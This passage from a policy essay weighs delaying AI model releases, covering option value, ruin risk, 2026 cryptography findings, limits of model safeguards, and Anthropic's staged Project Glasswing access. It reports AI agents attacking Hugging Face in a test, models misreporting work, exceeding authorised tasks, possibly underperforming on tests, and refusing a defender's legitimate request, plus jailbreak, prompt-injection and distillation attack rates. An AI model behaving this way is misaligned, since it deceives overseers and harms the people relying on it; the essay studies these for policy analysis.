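Waiting is also a bad choice if it teaches the developer nothing. Releasing the model after the period of limited access would still carry a 10% chance of losing 100. That expected loss of 10 would cancel out the 10 in benefits from the remaining period, so waiting would be worth only the initial 2. Henry's planners also value waiting at 2, because they treat the average loss as certain. They compare 10 with 2 and release the model immediately, overlooking the chance to learn something and act on it. In this example, that chance is worth 9, the difference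 between 11 and 2. Arrow and Fisher call this kind of benefit "quasi-option value".

A delay can be useful even if nobody learns anything about the model. Suppose hospitals and banks use the time to repair their systems, so that a dangerous model would cause a loss of 10 instead of 100. Waiting is then worth 2 + 10 − 1 = 11.

| Situation | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting one period |
|---|---|---|
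| The harm is irreversible, and waiting reveals the danger | 10 | 11 |
| The developer can stop the harm after one period, at a loss of 20 | 17 | 11 |
| The harm is irreversible, and waiting achieves nothing | 10 | 2 |
| The harm is irreversible, and defenders use the time to cut the possible loss to 10 | 10 | 11 |

In this example, then, waiting pays only if the harm is irreversible and the delay produces knowledge or protection.

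Waiting isn't always better when both conditions are met, because it also has a downside. If the chance of danger were 5% instead of 10%, releasing now would be worth 15 and waiting 11.5. The two choices are equal when the chance is just under 9%. If the possible loss were 1,000, however, waiting would be better whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 0.8%. With the original figures, the period of limited access must also expose a dangerous model at least eight times in nine for waiting to be worthwhile, even if it never raises a false alarm.

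Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Withdrawing a model might cause a loss of 20 in its first month, but a far larger loss once hospitals have reorganised their work around it. If that loss rose above 80, waiting would again be the better choice.

### Learning before release and learning from use

Two economic models lead to opposite conclusions about how fast a society should adopt AI, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn.

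In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology is more productive but might cause a disaster. The damage would be greater if more people used it, and a sector that had adopted it might be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger over time, regardless of how much they use the technology.

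Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike would help, but would not generally be enough to correct the problem.

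In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) questions the assumption that people will learn about a technology's harms however little they use it. If regulators learn about harms by seeing them occur, slow adoption also delays that learning. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

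Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in a million conversations. If forty organisations each hold ten conversations a day for two months, there is only about a 2% chance that any of them will see it. After a general release, a million customers holding ten conversations a day would almost certainly see it on the first day. General release would reveal the fault with little harm if it only produced a wrong invoice, but if it helped someone start an epidemic, the fault might not be discovered until the epidemic had begun.

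The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on the danger. Before release, testers can check whether a model is able to attack computer systems, but they will find it much harder to predict how it will change the way people vote or whom they trust. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to use simulations and adversarial testing instead of waiting for observed harm. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, because even a perfectly designed policy would not prevent all of them.

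Gans's argument is much weaker for publishing weights than for offering a hosted model. Learning quickly is useful because people can then respond, but a developer that has published a model's weights has lost its most effective response. Both papers study how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology, so they are more useful for deciding how gradually to widen access than whether a panel should refuse a particular model.

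### When the loss would be total

The worked example assumes that people can weigh the loss against the benefits and carry on afterwards. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), argue that this approach fails when the possible loss is total and permanent, such as human extinction, which they call ruin. They would reserve the precautionary principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, and use ordinary risk management for everything else.

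Their argument relies on repetition. If each of *n* releases carries the same independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each release carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of survival falls below half after 69 releases and is about 37% after 100. A society that keeps accepting such bets will almost certainly lose everything in the end, including whatever it gained along the way, even though each release might look like a good bet with its 99% chance of some gain. Taleb and colleagues therefore want those who propose such an activity to show that it is safe, rather than have others show that it is dangerous.

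It is hard to decide which risks of ruin to take seriously, because someone with enough imagination can describe a path to catastrophe for almost any new technology. Taleb and colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which they thought could do irreversible damage to ecosystems around the world. Two years later, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that foods from such crops were less safe than other foods. This finding does not rule out a rare ecological disaster, but hardly any evidence could, so a panel that held AI to the same standard might never approve anything.

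The arithmetic also depends on every release being equally risky. If each release is half as risky as the one before, starting from 1%, the total risk of ruin stays below 2% no matter how many releases follow. So a delay helps if people use it to make the next release safer. Leaving more time between equally dangerous releases postpones ruin without making it less likely.

To use the ruin argument against a particular model, a panel would need a credible account of how releasing it could lead to a total loss, for example by letting many people make a pathogen that no existing defence could contain. An attack on a hospital or the theft of a country's tax records would not be ruin in this sense. For lesser losses like these, the panel has to weigh the harms of release against the benefits.

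### The irreversible costs of delay

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it can be worth paying to keep options open. But he points out that precautions may also have irreversible effects. For instance, a country that builds expensive equipment to reduce pollution cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless. He also observes that every decision is irreversible in some trivial sense, so calling something irreversible is not enough to decide what to do about it.

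Refusing to release an AI model can lead to deaths. If a model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year, a six-month delay could result in 500 deaths. Those deaths are as permanent as deaths from a cyberattack, but less visible because nobody can know which patients would have lived. In the worked example, raising the benefits of general release from 10 to 12 a period reverses the result, making release now worth 14 and waiting worth 12.8.

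Supporters of gating have a good reply when the delay is short and the most valuable uses can go ahead. A panel could let medical researchers use the model while the general public waits. If this raised the value of limited access from 2 to 5, waiting would be worth 14 in the original example, compared with 10 for releasing now. The panel can also end a delay at any time, but it cannot recall published weights.

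This reply is weaker if delays tend to last. Bommasani and colleagues' point about early choices applies to institutions as well as technologies, and a panel that a government sets up for one dangerous model could still be holding back harmless ones ten years later. Larkfield's model Wren, for example, stays restricted if the panel misses its deadline, so the delay can continue without anyone deciding to prolong it. Delays would be less likely to last if the panel had to hold a new hearing after 90 days and say what it expected to learn, or whom it expected to protect, by then.

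Delay could increase the risk of ruin. If a model could help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill most people, withholding it might be more dangerous than releasing it. The ruin argument applies to both risks, so a panel would have to judge which is more likely and which it could reduce more.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a discovery that allows a partial test of these ideas. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, hospitals and messaging services rely on encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they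 have always existed. The companies had already told the US government, and they chose not to publish their methods.

The government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier, on 2 December, in a joint statement from the White House's cyber office, the US cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA (2026) warned separately that the discoveries, together with concerns about future quantum computers, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics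 to withstand attacks from ordinary and quantum computers.

A separate paper, which Anthropic published on 30 November, caused some confusion. It concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a group of outside cryptographers examined the paper and found no practical break of the standards in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in this type of mathematics.

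Some early coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), linked the government's warning to that paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said that the two are unrelated and that the private findings do not affect the post-quantum standards. The second point matters for the value of waiting because it means organisations have something safer to move to.

#### Data that attackers have already recorded

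The harm here could be irreversible because spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes this as a known surveillance strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later".

Suppose a foreign intelligence service records a hospital's encrypted traffic from 2026 onwards. The hospital switches to post-quantum encryption in 2029, and the service becomes able to break the old encryption in 2031. Everything sent after the switch is safe, but the hospital cannot re-encrypt the copies the service already holds. A login code from 2026 will be useless by 2031, but a patient's HIV diagnosis may still be sensitive.

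Now suppose releasing a model would have given the service this ability in 2027. Holding the model back until 2031 protects the login codes and any other secrets that expire by then. It also prevents the service from reading the hospital's messages as they arrive during the two years before the switch. But it only postpones the exposure of the diagnosis. To protect future patients' diagnoses, the hospital has to switch sooner, since each month before the switch adds another month of records that the service will eventually be able to read.

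Some equipment poses a similar problem. The NSA warns that devices often contain built-in cryptographic checks that are difficult or impossible to update, so equipment bought today without post-quantum protection could remain vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

#### Whether the time is useful

Testing the models before release produced knowledge that some organisations are already using to protect themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, has also brought its target forward to 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance, according to Arab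 News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

Other organisations will take much longer. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as their target for upgrading encryption. Otto puts the deadline for US federal agencies at 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies must move their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, and the rest by 2035. Holding back a model for three months would therefore leave most organisations exposed, unless the delay was part of a longer effort to speed up the upgrade.

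Going faster has drawbacks too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a repeat of the preparations for the year 2000, but without the years organisations then had to plan and test their changes. Hurried upgrades cost more and can take important systems out of service. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised most users to take a measured approach, but urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. A good delay would give these organisations time to upgrade first without forcing everyone else to upgrade at once.

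Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Soghoian notes that the government has not said which encryption methods they affect, and he understands that the people who know have promised to keep quiet. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would set earlier dates for retiring older ones, but its statement does not appear to have covered the private findings. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a Financial Times report in which the technical director of Britain's cyber security centre called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could exploit them or how much a public release of the models would help them do so.

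The official assessment that there is no immediate, widespread threat is consistent with the call to hurry. If attackers cannot yet exploit the weaknesses, people still have time to protect information they have not yet sent. Waiting until an attack is practical would expose everything attackers had recorded by then.

#### Stopping research and withholding a model

The New York Times reported that, before issuing its public warning, the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. According to Cornelißen's account of the report, the agency wanted any further work done only by a small, separate team that coordinated closely with it. By 4 December neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. The next day the companies defended their research, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)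 treated their statement as apparent confirmation that the research was continuing.

The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, since laboratories outside America also do research. They cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), an essay by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on cryptography. Goldwasser argues that trying to break cryptography makes it stronger. People come to trust an encryption method after many experts have failed to break it, and if an expert does break it, everyone else can replace it before an enemy exploits the same flaw.

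Research carries its own risk because someone could steal the results, such as a new way of breaking encryption. CBS News points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hackers. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they have a commercial interest in continuing the research, which is a reason to want outside checks on those precautions.

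Even if the companies are right about research, that alone doesn't justify releasing the models. Researchers who find a weakness in private can warn defenders without helping attackers, whereas releasing a model that can find such weaknesses could help both. If adversaries would need two years to find a weakness themselves, a model that revealed it to them today would deprive defenders of two years to prepare. The companies appear to accept this distinction, since they are strengthening safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

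## Why a well-behaved model can still be unsafe to release

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on model-level safety when they strengthen their models' safeguards against code-breaking. The third premise of the case for gating is that such measures are not enough.

### Two questions about one model

A developer's safety team and a release panel ask different questions about the same model, and they need different evidence to answer them.

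| | Does this model behave as intended? | Is the world acceptable once anyone can use it? |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | The model's answers and actions | Attackers, defenders, shared systems and rival models |
| Typical evidence | How often it refuses dangerous requests or exceeds its instructions | How many flaws remain unrepaired, and how quickly victims could recover |
| Who has the evidence | Mostly the developer | Hospitals, banks, software makers and governments |
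| What could change the answer | Retraining the model or adding a safeguard | A round of repairs, or a rival's release |

Suppose a hospital's security officer asks Wren, a hypothetical model made by Larkfield, to find flaws in patient-record software and show that they are real. Wren does, and the hospital fixes them. A thief posing as a security officer then makes the same request about the same software and gets the same answer. Wren has behaved as Larkfield intended both times. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who asked and on how many other hospitals have fixed the flaws.

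Engineers have long assessed machines in the setting where people will use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, it covers the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers typically assess frontier models "upstream", checking whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. A generally released model is much harder to assess downstream than a car, because it becomes available for every application at once.

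### What behavioural tests can establish

Alignment training adjusts a model to pursue its developer's and users' aims within set limits, which usually includes refusing dangerous requests. Developers then test the model in difficult situations, count how often it acts as intended, and publish the results in a document called a system card.

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be capable of more damage in the wrong hands. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's programming tool, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was also harder to jailbreak. Yet it was the first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview*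 (2026) explains that Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person ...".

Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but they cannot rule it out. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Even if a model completed 54,000 tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. With millions of users, failures at that rate would soon occur.

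Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of its system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in some biology tests, which would make it look less capable than it is. The mixed scores could also mean that its biological abilities had barely changed.

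Training can also remove the faults that testers look for without removing their cause. Several kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate to almost zero in Astra, but this did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He compared the process to "whack-a-mole", according to the news site Transformer. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation of the summer's incidents to test Astra. In it, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its task and invented identities to deceive the project's developers.

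Better tests could reduce all of these problems, but they would still not count the hospitals' unrepaired flaws.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection. It concerns misuse that a model would assist even if its training had worked perfectly and nobody had jailbroken it.

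Like Anderljung and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor start by observing that harm usually depends on how people use an output. A phishing email, for example, might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to open a link. A real colleague could send the same words, since the malicious part is the web page behind the link.

The model usually cannot see the context in which its output will be used. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for an ordinary email and add the malicious link later. A more intelligent model would not solve the problem, because the request does not contain the missing information.

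A dangerous project can also consist largely of parts that look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about general biology. Propagandists may not need a model to write anything false, because they can put an accurate news summary in a misleading context. Their essay cites research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

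The model therefore has to treat many legitimate and malicious requests alike. Answering them all helps some attackers, but refusing them all fails people with good reasons to ask. In July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack, but they refused, according to Fortune (2026), so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. The refusals hindered a defender, while an attacker could have used the Chinese model too.

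Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. A developer can still reasonably block all nudity, because society loses much less from that than it would from blocking email writing. Refusals therefore work best where few people have a legitimate use for the blocked content. Finding software flaws is close to the opposite case, because defenders need the same ability as attackers.

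The essay supports the third premise but draws a different conclusion from it. It argues for putting most defences where attacks take effect, such as email filters and lists of malicious websites, and expresses doubt that publishing a model's weights always matters much. It calls for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. It concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but substantial risk by making it easier to produce intimate images without consent. The conclusion about software flaws predates models as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

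Someone who favours gating can accept the whole argument and add that, if people's safety depends on defences outside the model, a developer should not release a dangerous model to everyone before those defences are ready.

### How well safeguards hold

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. An imperfect safeguard can also be worth having. If it forces attackers to spend more time and money, or puts them at greater risk of arrest, many will give up.

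Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They consider it far easier to monitor accounts than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and can use an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent. They also think the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter people. Such monitoring requires a hosted model.

Safeguards can improve considerably and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. One of OpenAI's recent tests measures resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra 99.79%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success against Sol and a 19% chance against Astra. After 1,000 attempts, the chance against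 Astra would be 88%. The value of the improvement therefore depends on whether someone notices and stops a persistent attacker.

Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of how the model responded to requests for help with a hazardous biological task. SecureBio tested some versions without OpenAI's classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous use.

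- An early version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of the requests, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.
- After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%, still without classifiers.
- Every version with the full set of safeguards refused 100% throughout.

In this test, the classifiers would have made up for the model's missing refusals, which is a good argument for having several layers of safeguards. But SecureBio delivered its first findings only 18 days before the public release. It noted that people might bypass the classifiers and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals still matter.

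In OpenAI's early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making both models refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this blocks some legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity work that OpenAI allows.

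Even a safeguard that always works doesn't cover other models trained on the protected model's outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained this way can pick up advanced abilities without the original's safeguards, and that harmless answers about programming may teach it skills that are useful in attacks. The most valuable training material is the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone can still collect the ordinary answers, however, because the model has to show them to its users. Attackers can also go to whichever company has the weakest safeguards.

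### Twelve people out of 1.2 billion

If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million wants to do serious harm, that is 1,200 people. Safeguards that stop 99% of them would still let 12 through. These figures are invented, and small changes in the assumptions would change the result considerably.

| Assumption | People who get through |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 99% of the 1,200 people | 12 |
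| Safeguards stop 99.9% of them | About 1 |
| Safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and each person makes 100 independent attempts | About 760 |
| The same, but the developer permanently excludes anyone after three blocked attempts | About 36 |
| The developer publishes the weights, and all 1,200 use copies without safeguards | 1,200 |

A claim that safeguards are "99% effective" therefore means little unless the developer says whether they stop 99% of attempts or 99% of the people who try. The fourth row shows how much protection monitoring can add beyond refusals if banned users cannot return under another name.

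Stricter safeguards would stop more of the 1,200 malicious users but would also block more harmless ones. If safeguards wrongly block 0.1% of harmless users, they turn away 1.2 million people, or about a thousand for each malicious user they stop. A developer that treated every blocked request as a sign of bad intent would nearly always be wrong.

The 12 people who get through have only obtained useful help from the model. To cause an epidemic, they would still have to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work without infecting themselves, and spread the pathogen. If one person in ten succeeds at each step, there is about a 1.2% chance that any of the 12 completes all three. But the model may help with these steps too, and if its advice raised the success rate at each step to one in two, the chance would rise to 80%. A panel therefore needs to know how much the model helps with the whole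 project, and whether the same people could have managed without it.

A cyberattacker must also find a target with an unrepaired flaw, get past its other defences, and do the damage before the victim can detect the intrusion and restore its systems. A model can do much more here because the work needs no laboratory, so the main obstacle is the target's security. According to Infobae, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model in its tests managed to attack a fully protected target.

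The third premise is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. In both cases, 12 people might be too few to matter if the harm stayed with their immediate victims, but one successful attack could be enough if it spread through software shared by thousands of hospitals or started an epidemic.

### Good behaviour and preparation

A model may behave well or badly whether or not society is prepared for it, which gives four combinations. The cases below are invented, except the attack on Hugging Face.

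| | Prepared society | Unprepared society |
|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved model | A model writes emails on request. Criminals use some of them for phishing, but filters block the malicious links. | Wren does what its users ask and refuses openly criminal requests. Hospitals have repaired only 60% of the flaws it can find. |
| Badly behaved model | An agent exceeds its task and tries to change a bank's payment records. The bank requires a clerk to approve each change, and the clerk refuses. | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The models that Hugging Face first asked for help refused. |

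Better alignment training would help with both cases in the bottom row but would do nothing for the hospitals, which need to have the software repaired or access to Wren limited. The bank example shows that outside defences can also contain a badly behaved model, but only when someone has foreseen the danger. The same bank might have no check on an agent that misreported its work to managers.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

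That last problem contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

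The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but also more dangerous if the agent ignores its limits. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

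OpenAI based this refusal on evidence about the model itself. It concluded that customers should not hand long tasks to an agent that might exceed its instructions and misreport the result, and it could conclude this without knowing how many hospitals remained unrepaired. An outside panel could refuse a release for the same reason, because a fault that one company can manage in its own tests becomes more serious when millions of people delegate work to the same model.

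Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But when reporting on its work, it more often failed to mention obstacles it had met, a fault similar to one of those that stopped GPT-6.1's release. In published remarks, Jain gave no figure for the release standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI lowered it.

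GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI tested it internally on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. According to Infobae, the model ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could therefore be satisfied with the new model's behavior and still have reason to worry about who would use it.

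OpenAI combines the two approaches in practice. For GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitored its use, and initially opened its most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a formal version. A regulator would score each deployment for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records, and would approve it only if every score passed a minimum, so good alignment could not make up for serious harm to third parties. The proposal is untested, and two of its scales would have to be reversed, because it defines risk and third-party effects as amounts of harm but requires both scores to exceed a minimum.

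### What each approach can do alone

Only model-level work can make a model more reliable. A panel could have refused to approve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could not have made the model report its actions honestly. Model-level work can also protect people before any release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a gate that applied only to general release would not have stopped them. Refusals and monitoring can respond to individual requests, whereas a panel makes one decision for everyone.

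A release gate can reduce the risk from a model that does exactly what its users ask. The panel in Larkfield's case can consider how many flaws the hospitals have repaired, whether a competitor already sells the same ability, and whether many institutions would fail at the same time. It can have Larkfield check customers' identities, which Wren can't verify from what they tell it. It can also delay Wren's public release until the hospitals have repaired more flaws.

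## Staged access and the time it gives defenders

A panel that delays Wren's public release until hospitals have repaired more flaws relies on the fourth premise, that holding a model back gives defenders useful time. Under staged access, the people who maintain important systems get the model first and use it to find and repair flaws. Access widens once an attacker with the same model would find much less to exploit. This works only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get the capability from somewhere else. In 2026, Anthropic ran a large trial to test whether they can.

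### Adaptation and its deadline

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides the path to harm into stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, and that use does immediate damage, which may have wider effects. Restricting a release acts on the early stages by limiting who has the capability. Adaptation acts on the later stages, and the paper defines it as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent.

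People can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. With attacks on hospitals, prosecutors could deter some attackers, hospitals could fix the flaws that others would exploit, and good backups would let a hospital restore its records after a successful attack. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which become harder to maintain as more developers reach the same capability and also block beneficial uses.

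In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to defenders an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a frontier model first shows a capability and ends when that capability is widely available. The first developer to reach a capability usually spends a great deal, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Keeping the capability scarce permanently would therefore mean controlling more and more people. Toner thinks governments should instead build defences before the buffer ends.

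A gate does not create this buffer, but it affects who can use the capability in the meantime. If Larkfield sold Wren to everyone on the first day, attackers would get it at the same time as the hospitals, even if competitors needed another six months to copy it. Defenders' head start, the time they have with a capability before potential attackers get it, is

head start = earliest date attackers get the capability − date defenders get it

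Defenders' head start ends when attackers first get a model with the same capability, whether through a general release, a rival's model, published weights, theft or a shared password. If Larkfield gives hospitals access to Wren in January and a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model in May, the hospitals' head start is four months, even if Larkfield delays Wren's general release until December.

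### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of these thousands of flaws without human guidance.

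One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, even though automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

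Anthropic said it restricted access to the model because it expected other developers, including some that might not use it safely, to reach the same ability soon, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

Eleven partners got access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined too. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. On 2 June it announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare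 that the original group had hardly covered (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

#### Unauthorised users

The restriction failed in a small way on its first day. Bloomberg, citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

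No harm appears to have followed, and Anthropic could still close the accounts because it had kept the weights. But by the formula above, these users had reduced the head start to zero, so the hospitals would have had no protected time if the users had been criminals.

#### How the restriction ended

The public got access to a model of this class nine weeks after the announcement. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from saying that no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing the model.

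According to Mondaq (2026), the US government issued the order that led to June's shutdown because of reports that people could override Fable 5's safeguards, and lifted the order on 30 June. This left outsiders little time to check what had changed.

Anthropic's test for ending the restriction concerned the model's safeguards and included no target for repairs. This was a model-level test, in the terms of the third premise, even though the restriction was meant to give the rest of the world time to prepare.

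Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. Its successor for Glasswing members was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day as Fable 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Mondaq mistakenly calls Mythos Preview, the April model, Mythos 5, which makes it look as though Anthropic held back one model in April and released it in June. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, it scored 78% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models develop working attacks, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before Fable 5.

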